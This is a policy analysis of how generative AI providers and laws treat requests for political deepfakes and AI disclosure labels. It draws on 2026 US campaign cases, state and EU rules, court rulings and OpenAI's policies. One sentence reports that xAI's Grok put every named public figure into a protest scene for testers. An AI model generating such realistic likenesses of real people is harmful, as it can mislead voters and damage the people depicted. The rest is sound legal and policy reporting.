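# How generative models should handle requests for political media that must carry an AI disclosure

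## The requests at issue and the people who handle the result

Political campaigns now make advertisements with generative AI models, which produce images, sound and video from written instructions. Many governments have responded with disclosure laws, which require someone to tell viewers that AI made or altered a political item. Most of these laws apply to the sponsor, meaning the campaign, group or person who publishes or pays for the item. They usually don't cover the provider, the company that offers the model. So when someone asks a model for an item that will need a disclosure, the provider often must decide for itself what the model should do.

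Take a campaign worker who opens a video model and asks for a photorealistic 20-second clip for an election advertisement. In the clip, the rival candidate looks into the camera and confesses to taking a bribe. No bribe ever happened, and the rival never said anything of the kind. This confession video is a deepfake in the plainest sense: realistic AI-made media that falsely shows a real person or event as authentic. (Legal definitions vary.)

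Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the Republican Ken Paxton ran an AI-made ad about the Democrat James Talarico in the 2026 Texas Senate race. In the ad, a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Other clips of Talarico are harder to classify. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that footage of him reading out posts from X was fake, although the posts were real.

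Now suppose the same campaign wants to clone its own candidate's voice to deliver, in Spanish, a speech the candidate gave in English. The candidate has agreed to this and stands by every word. Voters may still dislike it. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a survey of likely voters by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. In it, 95% called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. The question as Greenwood gives it does not mention translation, and voters might object less if it did.

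The campaign might instead ask for a cheering crowd to put behind a real speech. Rogelberg notes that AI in ads can be anything from a substitute for stock footage, such as a handshake, to the likeness of a candidate. A generated crowd could fall at either end of that range. It is decoration behind a slogan, but it misleads viewers about how many people came if it appears behind a real speech in what looks like a real hall.

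A fourth request is for an obvious cartoon of the rival as a burglar carrying a sack of cash. Nobody would mistake it for footage, but it makes much the same accusation as the confession video. Campaigns in a single race can use both styles. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes a Kentucky House primary in which one ad used deepfakes to show the Republican Thomas Massie dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen. Ads supporting Massie featured an elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap.

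### From the user to the viewer

In the confession case, the user who writes the prompt knows that the bribe is invented and that the clip is meant for an advertisement, but can leave both facts out. Users are not always campaign staff. Fans made many of the AI videos that the California candidate Spencer Pratt shared on social media this year, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Such a fan may never have thought about election law or meant to make an advertisement.

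The model and its provider have access to the prompt, any photograph or recording that the user uploads, and whatever the provider knows about the account. They control whether the item is made and what the file contains when it is delivered. At this stage it is also certain that AI made the item, while people who handle it later may have to take that on trust. Most of the missing information is about what will happen next: who will publish the clip, in which state, how close to polling day, and whether somebody will add a label first. If the user doesn't say, a model may also be unable to tell an invented confession from a re-enactment of a real one.

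Next an editor cuts the clip to length, adds music and a voiceover, and exports a new file. The editor can add a label or crop one out, and a label can also go missing by accident. In Indiana in 2024, an ad from Mike Braun's campaign reached television stations without its disclaimer. *Part IV* of the Abundance Institute's series on AI and elections reports that, according to a campaign adviser, the stations had received an earlier version by mistake.

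The sponsor decides to publish and usually has the duty to disclose. It is best placed to do so because it knows where and when the item will run, can take legal advice, and ought to know whether the events in the clip took place. It may know less about how the item was made. For example, a campaign that buys a finished ad from a consultant could be unsure which shots were filmed with a camera.

The sponsor sends the item to a platform, which is the broadcaster, social network or advertising service that carries it. The platform sees the finished file and whatever the sponsor declares about it. It can add its own label and sometimes refuse the item, but it has little means of checking the declaration. In PBS Wisconsin's 2024 coverage of the state's disclosure law, the journalism professor Michael Wagner asked how stations could know for sure that a video was AI-generated. The legislature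 had recognized this problem. The law's $1,000 penalty falls on the group running the ad, and an amendment shielded broadcasters from liability.

Even when a platform holds a declaration, outsiders can struggle to use it. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* describes how researchers at New York University went through political ads in Meta's and Google's public libraries by hand, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created". They tried exporting the ads to search them by keyword, but the exported data didn't include the AI labels.

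Viewers come last and see only the finished item. They decide whether to believe it and whether to pass it along. For *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026), ABC7 New York reporters showed voters some AI ads from the race for governor. One voter thought the campaign was using AI "to trick people". Another was also bothered but reasoned that everybody else was doing it.

Nobody in this chain has both full knowledge and full control. The provider can shape the file when it is created, but the facts that determine whether it needs a disclosure may not exist yet. The sponsor has those facts but also has the strongest motive not to disclose.

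### Labels, marks and the choice of response

A visible label is a notice that a viewer can see or hear, such as on-screen text or a spoken statement. It needs no special software, but it works only while it stays in the picture or on the soundtrack. A labelled item can still be offensive. Cole (2026) recalls in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* that Andrew Cuomo's 2025 campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI video full of racist stereotypes and labelled it as AI.

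A machine-readable mark is a sign of AI origin that software can detect. One kind is provenance metadata, a signed record of how a file was made that is attached to the file, as in the C2PA standard. The record can be fairly detailed, but it is stored alongside the picture and can be separated from it.

The other kind is a watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels or sound, as in Google's SynthID. Because the signal is part of the content, it can't be lost the way a separate attachment can. Viewers won't notice either kind of mark unless software checks for it and shows them the result.

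Software can already connect a political image to the company whose tools produced it. In June 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott posted what looked like a female version of Talarico. According to PolitiFact, Google's assistant, Gemini, identified all or most of the picture as generated or edited with Google's AI tools. That establishes where the image came from, but not whether it fooled anyone or whether Abbott should have labeled it.

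A provider that receives one of the four requests can respond in three ways:

- **Refuse.** The model declines to make the item, or a filter blocks it. The model may offer something else, such as a script or a cartoon.
- **Label.** The model makes the item, and the provider adds a visible label, a machine-readable mark or both before the user gets the file.
- **Leave disclosure to the user.** The model makes the item without a visible label, and the provider relies on the user or sponsor to disclose. It may add a reminder, or write the obligation into its terms of use.

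Providers can combine these approaches. One company might refuse the confession video, label the crowd and leave the cartoon unlabeled. Another might watermark everything it generates and leave visible labels to the sponsor.

### How many such ads there are

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University, keeps a running count of US political ads that sponsors made or enhanced with AI. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (4 September 2026) reports at least 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending on them. The project found no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads, which accounted for 78% of the spending. By those percentages, sponsors spent about 1.6 times as much on the average unlabelled ad as on the average labelled one.

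The spending total then rose quickly, reaching $137 million in mid-October in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Greenwood and Rogelberg give the details behind this figure. The ads ran in 34 states. The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle.

| Count published in 2026 | Ads identified | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
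|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |

Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and 88% of the money. This matters to a provider choosing a policy because, in this cycle, any rule that restricted AI political ads would have mainly affected Republicans, even if its wording was neutral.

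All of these figures are undercounts, and the group's search method also affects which kinds of ads are counted. The group followed news reports of AI ads, searched for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, and checked its own tracking for AI visuals and deepfakes. When the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published the first count in May, its co-director Michael Franz said that the team could catch obvious deepfakes but missed less obvious uses. Of the four requests, the confession video would probably be counted, but the crowd and the translated voice could easily be missed.

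Searching for disclaimers also makes labelled ads easier to find than unlabelled ones, so the real share of AI ads without a label is probably above 69%. News coverage may bias the figure a little in the other direction, because an undisclosed deepfake is more newsworthy than a disclosed one. The apparent fall in labelling, from 48% to 27%, may mean that sponsors became less open over the summer, or that the researchers got better at finding unlabelled ads. The group's own coders had barely started work in May, and by September the list also included ads they had spotted.

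The 69% in the Wesleyan figures measures how often sponsors did not disclose their use of AI, which was not necessarily illegal. No federal rule requires a disclaimer. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counts more than 30 states with some law on AI-generated media in political advertising as of June, leaving many with none. State disclosure requirements commonly cover deceptive depictions and exempt satire, so an ad showing a generated handshake may not need a disclaimer. Finding out how often nondisclosure was illegal would require checking each ad against the law of the state where it ran.

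### The Blakeman advertisement

A case from New York shows how awkward that check can be. Bruce Blakeman, the 2026 Republican nominee for governor, posted a 43-second video on 1 September. In it, lifelike AI versions of his opponent, the Democratic incumbent Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a sunny park in the style of a prescription-drug commercial. A voiceover calls Hochul a "political delusion pill". Goldin (2026) points out in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that small text throughout the video names Blakeman's campaign as the payer, and nothing in it mentions AI.

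New York's law applies to anyone who "distributes or publishes" a political communication containing materially deceptive media and has "actual knowledge" of the deception. They must add a notice that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated", unless it is satire or parody. Blakeman's knowledge is hardly in doubt, since he defended the ads in person, so the main question is whether the exemption applies. He told a local television station that people find the video humorous and that satire has been part of American politics for 250 years, while Hochul's campaign called it lying.

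The argument was already months old when the park video appeared. In May, City & State (2026) asked the campaign about an earlier AI video it had posted without a disclaimer, and a spokesperson claimed the parody exemption. The state Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections on 10 August, three weeks before the park video, so that video cannot have prompted it. Hughes (2026) reports in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* that Newsday had found at least 17 videos with apparent AI content between January and mid-July, some showing Hochul and Mamdani as thieves, basketball players or "South Park" characters. Many of Blakeman's AI ads ended with a disclosure, so the campaign evidently knew how to label an ad, but some had none.

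The park video falls between the confession video and the cartoon. The faces and voices imitate real people so closely that Goldin says it looks at first like a typical campaign ad, but the premise is absurd enough that many viewers would realize within seconds that the scene is fake. The board's spokesperson declined to comment on the complaint, and no ruling on it was publicly known by early December 2026. A model that received the same request today would have to guess what New York counts as satire.

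## What disclosure laws require and whom they bind

Most American laws on political deepfakes, like New York's, bind whoever publishes or distributes the item. A handful bind platforms instead. The European Union, California, China and India impose duties on providers, but those laws cover synthetic media in general, political or not.

### State laws that bind the sponsor

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election-deepfake laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some deepfakes outright. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list of state bills that the advocacy group updated on 21 October, shows no state joining the 31 after June.

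Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* counts 29 states rather than 31, perhaps because it leaves out California and Hawaii, where courts have ruled against such laws. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 but lists Oregon as a fourth state with a ban. Oregon's law is better described as a disclosure law because a campaign can comply by labelling the item.

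A typical disclosure law applies only to realistic fakes. Oregon's definition, which VanderHart quotes in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (2026), covers a depiction that a reasonable person would believe shows a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, when what it shows did not occur. Tennessee's new 2026 law goes further and requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that a campaign makes wholly or partly with generative AI, according to the compliance firm State and Federal Communications (2026). If so, a campaign ad with an AI-generated image of a handshake behind a slogan would need a label in Tennessee but most likely not in Oregon.

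The distributor's state of mind often matters too. MultiState reports that some states require proof of intent to deceive, while others penalize distributors who knew or should have known that the content was fake. According to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, Minnesota bans unauthorized deepfakes circulated with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election.

Many of the laws apply only for a set period before an election, most commonly 90 days. Texas uses 30 days, Montana 60 for certain elections, and Colorado 60 before a primary and 90 before a general election, while Maryland's ban applies all year. The confession video from the previous section could therefore need a label in September but not in June.

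States also differ on what the label must say. California's AB 2355, which applies to political committees, prescribes the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." This is a process label, meaning one that tells viewers how an item was made. Vermont also requires the label to state that the item "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", a much more damaging statement for a sponsor to put on its own ad. Some states specify a font size, while others require only a clear statement.

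Colorado additionally requires a deepfake's metadata to include the disclosure statement, the identity of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time of its creation. The sponsor has the legal duty, but a provider's software could write all of this automatically when it delivers the file. Washington also requires labels in metadata, according to Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

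Exemptions usually cover satire, news reporting and platforms that only carry the item. Broadcasters may still have to warn viewers when they show a suspected fake in a news report. In most states the depicted candidate can sue the sponsor to get the ad taken down, but in Maryland only the state can act. Wiley describes penalties ranging from small fines to felony convictions and jail.

### Louisiana beside Maryland

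Two laws from 2026 would treat the same confession video in opposite ways. Louisiana's, from June, requires a clear warning on certain messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate and use AI to depict a candidate falsely. A sponsor that includes the warning has met its disclosure duty and can keep running the ad, though it could still be sued for defamation. If it omits the warning and either damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters, it risks a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

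Louisiana has a separate law for telephone calls. A call that uses AI to reproduce a public figure's voice must begin with an AI disclosure. The state's ethics board can impose a civil fine of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

Louisiana's June law excludes candidates for federal office, so it does not require an AI warning on a fake confession by a candidate for Congress. One likely reason is that the Federal Election Campaign Act supersedes state law "with respect to election to Federal office". How far that clause extends to AI labels is unsettled, and other states have not made the same exclusion. To follow Louisiana's law exactly, a provider would need to know which office the person in the video was seeking.

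In Maryland, labeling an unlawful deepfake does not make it lawful. The state's May 2026 law covers images, audio and video that falsely depict a person in a way that looks or sounds genuine. Prosecutors must show that someone knowingly or recklessly created, used or spread a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a voting decision. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine and five years in prison.

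Maryland's law separately requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and it leaves "harm" undefined. As the Kansas Press Association article notes, misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically establish a violation, so the confession video might be legal even in a state with a ban. However, the law covers creation, so it could apply to the campaign worker who makes the clip even if nobody has published it yet. Convicting the provider would be much harder because it would have to share the unlawful purpose.

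Congress has not set a baseline for disclosure. In August, Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power.

### Enforcement has mostly meant arguments about satire

Oregon passed its disclosure law in 2024, and the first test came this year. In the Republican primary for a congressional seat, Jonathan Lockwood posted several unlabelled AI videos about Democratic politicians. In one, Representative Janelle Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform and hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, Bynum has claws, Governor Tina Kotek has glowing red eyes, and they menace terrified children beside a statue of a winged goat. The second video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July.

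Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in a neighbouring district, complained in May, and the Secretary of State's office began to investigate. If the state takes Lockwood to court and wins, he could be fined up to $10,000. He denies breaking the law, points to its exemption for satire and parody, and has told officials that the videos are too outlandish to be mistaken for real events. Commenters on both videos noticed that they were made with AI. The investigation was still open when Axios asked about it in August.

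The demonic scene is easy for Lockwood to defend, and the locker-room video is somewhat harder. A third post may be the most deceptive. It appears to show an AI-generated crowd of rioters in black swarming Trump supporters in Portland, which a viewer could easily believe. But Oregon's definition concerns depictions of "a real individual", so a riot with no identifiable person in it may fall outside the law. Because Lockwood was running for federal office, he could also try the pre-emption argument that Louisiana's drafters avoided, although VanderHart reports only his satire and free-speech defences.

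Oregon's one other open case concerns a county commission candidate who may have used AI-generated images of herself. A campaign can evidently face a case over images of its own candidate as well as images of its opponent.

Montana's 2025 deepfake law led to a court ruling. A political committee run by the former legislator Dan Bartel mailed altered pictures of Republican candidates waving pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. The pictures were edited from real photographs of the candidates, according to a state senator in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Drew, in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, reports that two of the pictured lawmakers said the mailers broke the law. The committee sued in May 2026, and its objections include compelled disclaimers, according to its lawyers' case page,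 Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*.

Just before the August hearing, Montana's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and announced that he would dismiss all three complaints about them. This account comes from the winning side, in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The lawsuit continued, and in September Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee, finding that the law violated the First Amendment, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

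The Montana complaints show how unstable the satire exemption is in practice. The lawmakers considered the mailers deepfakes that would mislead Republican primary voters, but the regulator eventually decided they were satire. A picture of a politician holding a flag is physically plausible, so whether it reads as satire depends on what the viewer already knows about the politician.

### California's two lost cases

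AB 2655 was one of two California laws signed in September 2024 that came before federal judge John Mendez. It required large online platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, remove some of that content and label some of the rest. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed for the video site Rumble and other challengers, argues that these requirements would push platforms to censor too much.

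Mendez held in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act pre-empts the law, so he did not need to decide the free-speech question. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It probably protects a provider, whose own model produces the video, less than it protects a company that carries other people's videos.

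California appealed in September 2025 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The challengers' brief covers only AB 2655. The court could decide the case entirely on Section 230 and leave the law on labels unchanged.

AB 2839 matters more for labels. It applied to people who distributed "materially deceptive" election media, which it defined as digital content that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Satirists could publish such content only with a label. The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a mock campaign ad in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say on their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*, that he had already marked the video as parody. He objected to the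 much larger label that the state wanted.

In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (August 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California began by observing that the law singled out certain speech. The law covered false depictions that might harm a candidate's prospects but not those that might help. It also had milder rules for broadcasters and for candidates who posted fakes of themselves. Such distinctions trigger strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of pursuing it.

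California met the first half of that test because Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections, citing the 2024 robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. The state failed the second half. Mendez reasoned that defamation and privacy law already gave injured people a remedy, and that California had not shown that fact-checking and rebuttal would fail. AB 2839 also let any recipient of a deceptive item sue, when the state could have written a narrower law, such as one that let only injured candidates sue or one limited to lies about when and where to vote.

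The state argued that its satire rule was a modest disclosure requirement, like the notices in campaign-finance law, and that courts should judge it by a more lenient standard. Mendez disagreed and held that laws forcing people to add a message to non-commercial speech get strict scrutiny, even when the message is true. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". In many of the plaintiffs' videos, the required text would have filled the whole screen.

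The judge also refused to save the label rule by striking its font-size requirement. The remaining rule would have applied to satire and to fakes that candidates make of themselves, but not to serious attempts at deception, which are presumably the bigger problem. He also found the law too vague. When he asked the state's lawyer whether it covered the Harris video that had prompted the dispute, the lawyer would not take a position.

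The injunction stops California from enforcing AB 2839 only against Kohls and two other plaintiffs. It does not erase the statute, although anyone else the state pursued would cite the opinion. Mendez held that the law's discrimination by content and viewpoint tainted all of its applications, so *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* oversimplifies the California case when it attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to the lack of an exemption for satire.

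AB 2355, which requires candidates and committees to disclose AI in their ads, was not part of the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that it remained law after the first injunction. Because AB 2355 amends California's campaign-finance statute, the state would also have a stronger argument for the lenient standard that Mendez refused to apply to satire. Public Citizen lists another California bill on election deepfakes, AB 502, as enacted in September 2026.

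### Hawaii, and what the rulings leave standing

Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited people from recklessly distributing materially deceptive election media between February and election day unless they attached a disclaimer. On 30 January 2026, a federal judge permanently blocked the law in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. According to State and Federal Communications' summary, the judge reasoned, much as in California, that the state had a compelling interest but had not tailored the law narrowly, and that speakers had to guess at the "risk" their content posed. The judge suggested voter-education campaigns and existing defamation law as alternatives.

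The Hawaii ruling raises a problem for labels that smaller print would not solve. The court objected to the forced disclaimer because it changed the message and effect of political speech, particularly satire. California's label would have crowded out the plaintiffs' videos, but a legislature could answer that complaint by requiring smaller print.

Even so, none of these rulings holds that a state can never require a label on a realistic, non-satirical attack ad from a campaign. Mendez touched on the question when he faulted the severed version of AB 2839 for not requiring labels on deceptive content generally. A law that required them would avoid that objection, but on his reasoning it would still face strict scrutiny. The judgments in California, Hawaii and Montana come from trial courts, whose opinions do not bind other judges. Oregon is in the Ninth Circuit with those three states, so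 a First Amendment ruling from that appeals court would directly affect Lockwood's case.

The rulings do not stop providers from choosing to label their models' output or refuse requests, because the First Amendment restrains only governments. But a state that ordered providers to put visible warnings on political videos could expect the same compelled-speech challenge that California and Hawaii lost.

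### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers, its term for professional users of an AI system. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and to make available a way to detect the mark. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes to the people who see or hear them. Both duties apply from 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market before then have until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty.

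The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will use them as a starting point.

A provider's technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so provenance metadata, watermarks and other techniques can all count. Standard editing, including noise reduction and small colour corrections, is exempt, but synthesizing realistic speech in a particular person's voice is not. The duty covers providers outside the Union when people use their system's output in the Union, unless that use was incidental or unforeseeable. It also covers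 open-source systems.

Article 50(2) does not require the provider to add a visible label. The Commission allows one as a complementary measure that could help deployers meet their own duty, but insists that deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. Viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools or extra steps, and a watermark or metadata record does not meet that requirement. A campaign that takes a properly watermarked confession video from a model and publishes it unlabelled has broken Article 50(4), even though the provider met all its legal obligations.

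The definition of a deepfake is wide, covering AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. One of the Commission's examples is a generated video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech to an audience. The deployer's intention does not matter. If the foreseeable audience includes children or older people who may be easier to fool, their likely reaction can be enough, because the test is not based on an average viewer. A campaign that clones its own candidate's voice for a Spanish speech would probably have to disclose this, even though the candidate approved every word.

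Deployers must disclose deepfakes even in evidently satirical works, but they may do so in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. The Commission gives the example of an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. It interprets "evidently" strictly, so a work whose satirical nature might be unclear to its audience needs the ordinary label. The Blakeman park video could need that label because it looks like a normal ad for its first few seconds. Pure fantasy can fall outside the disclosure duty, because a scene that defies physics and has no potential to mislead is not a deepfake.

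The duty to label in Article 50(4) does not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples of exempt uses include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The duty covers someone who acts on behalf of a campaign, but apparently not an independent fan, like those who made videos for Spencer Pratt in California.

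Suppose a campaign then reposts the fan's clip. On the Commission's reading, someone who only disseminates content that others made, and has no authority over the use of the AI system, is not a deployer. A company that commissions an ad and leaves every decision about AI to its agency is not a deployer either, but in that case the agency has the duty. For the reposted fan video, Article 50(4) may bind nobody, though other laws might still require a label. The provider's machine-readable mark would then be the only disclosure required under Article 50, which makes its durability more important than the division of labour suggests.

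Platforms have no labelling duty under Article 50 when they only carry content, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, may require the largest platforms to label deepfakes to reduce risks. Providers and deployers that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A Code of Practice from June 2026 offers one way to demonstrate compliance.

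### Provider duties in California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is separate from the state's election laws and applies to providers whose publicly available generative systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also supply a free detection tool and give users the option of including a visible label. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The amendment also adds duties for large platforms from 2027.

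China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers by default to add visible or audible labels to generated content that could confuse the public. Providers must also add hidden labels to the file's metadata. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first make the user's responsibilities clear in its user agreement, and must keep records of the request for at least six months. People who post synthetic content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels.

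India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video, and the platforms that carry it. The creation services must use technical measures to stop users from making unlawful content, including false depictions likely to deceive people about what a real person said or did. They must prominently label other synthetic content and embed permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and check the answer.

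India's rules come closest to specifying how a provider should answer the four requests. They point towards refusing the confession video and labelling the realistic crowd. In California, a provider can deliver the confession video with only a hidden mark if the user declines the visible label, and Article 50(2) allows the same in Europe. China's measures require a visible label on the video unless the user takes responsibility for omitting it. In all four places, the duty to mark depends on what the system produces, so a provider can meet it without knowing who will publish the clip or when the election is.

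| Law | Party bound | Trigger | Required act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US state disclosure law | Sponsor or other distributor | Realistic fake of a candidate, often within 90 days of an election | Visible label |
| Louisiana, June 2026 | Sponsor or other distributor | Campaign message that uses AI to depict a state or local candidate falsely | Clear warning |
| Maryland, May 2026 | Anyone who creates, uses or spreads the item | Deceptive deepfake, with intent to influence voting and actual or intended harm | Not to make or spread it; a label is no cure |
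| California AB 2355 | Candidates and committees | Ad that AI generated or substantially altered | Disclaimer in set words |
| California AB 2839 (not enforceable against the plaintiffs) | Distributors | Deceptive election media likely to harm a candidate or confidence in the result | Not to distribute it; label satire and candidates' fakes of themselves |
| California AB 2655 (blocked, appeal filed) | Large platforms | Deceptive election content that users post | Remove or label it, and take reports |
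| Hawaii Act 191 (blocked) | Distributors | Deceptive election media from February to election day | Disclaimer |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider | Synthetic image, audio, video or text beyond standard editing | Machine-readable mark and means of detection |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Deepfake made in professional use | Visible or audible disclosure, lighter for evident satire |
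| California SB 942 | Provider with over a million monthly users | Image, audio or video that its system creates | Hidden mark, optional visible label, detection tool |
| China's labelling measures | Provider, with further duties for platforms and users | Generated content, with a visible label where it could confuse the public | Visible label, which a user can decline on conditions, and metadata |
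| India's 2026 rules | Provider of creation tools, with further duties for platforms | Realistic synthetic audio or visual content | Block unlawful deception; label and mark the rest |

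## What providers' rules say and how their systems behave

The provider laws in Europe, California and China mostly specify how companies must mark files, and largely leave companies to decide which political requests to accept. Their decisions vary widely. Midjourney bans campaign images outright, while OpenAI bans campaign messaging "at scale". In late 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, put every public figure that outside testers named into a protest scene.

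### OpenAI's ban on campaign messaging

The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from 20 November, prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). A help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning more narrowly than the word suggests, as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The messaging can be text, sound or pictures, and the advocacy can be implied. The rule applies to every user, so it would cover fans like those who made videos for Spencer Pratt as well as campaign staff.

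Campaigns can still use ChatGPT for internal memos, research, compliance and data analysis, and for help with a speech or script if a person will deliver it. They can't use it to create campaign emails, robocalls, social media posts or personalised ads. Nor can they use it to tailor messages to particular groups of voters, even if a human reviews each message before it goes out. Fake endorsements and "deceptive synthetic media" are also prohibited. OpenAI says it restricts these uses because the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

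The article gives no number for "scaled". It tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale, or that automates distribution. A volunteer who makes one poster for a village hall probably isn't doing either. It is less clear whether the ban covers an advertising team that makes a single image and pays to show it to two million people. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirms that the ban extends to images and video but gives no threshold.

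A separate rule in the usage policies bars users from using someone's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". On its own, this rule might allow a prominently labelled deepfake, because a viewer who knows the scene is fake may not be confused. In this it resembles Louisiana's law, where a warning satisfies the disclosure duty. The campaign ban is closer to Maryland's law, since labelling a prohibited ad doesn't make it acceptable.

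A still picture of the rival accepting a bribe would break the likeness rule, and probably the policies' ban on defamation too. The cloned voice of the campaign's own candidate complies with the likeness rule because the candidate has consented, but a voice ad for mass distribution looks like campaign messaging. OpenAI allows campaigns to translate text, so the campaign could get the Spanish script and have a person read it. The cheering crowd and the burglar cartoon don't confuse anyone about a real person's likeness. Whether OpenAI permits them depends on how the campaign uses them, which the user may never mention.

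OpenAI prohibits users from deceiving people about the origin of AI-generated content, but it doesn't ask them to promise to label political items. It warns in its usage policies that company rules are "no substitute for legal requirements", so a sponsor with a disclosure duty in Vermont has to find the right wording itself.

On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of a photorealistic picture when someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or might discourage voting. The aim is to keep people from mistaking an imagined scene for evidence while still allowing social commentary. This would apply to a picture of officials shredding ballots, but not obviously to the bribe, which has nothing to do with casting or counting votes.

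### Which companies mark their output

OpenAI adds C2PA provenance metadata to its images and, since 2026, Google's SynthID watermark. Both are machine-readable, and OpenAI says the watermark can survive screenshots. It has also previewed a public tool that checks an image for both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the image generator it released this autumn, describes these two marks but no visible label. OpenAI therefore leaves visible disclosure to the user for the images it agrees to make.

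Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added a visible moving "Sora" watermark. This would not have met a sponsor's disclosure duty in California, where the law prescribes a whole sentence about artificial intelligence. Viewers also had to know what Sora was to recognize the watermark as an AI label.

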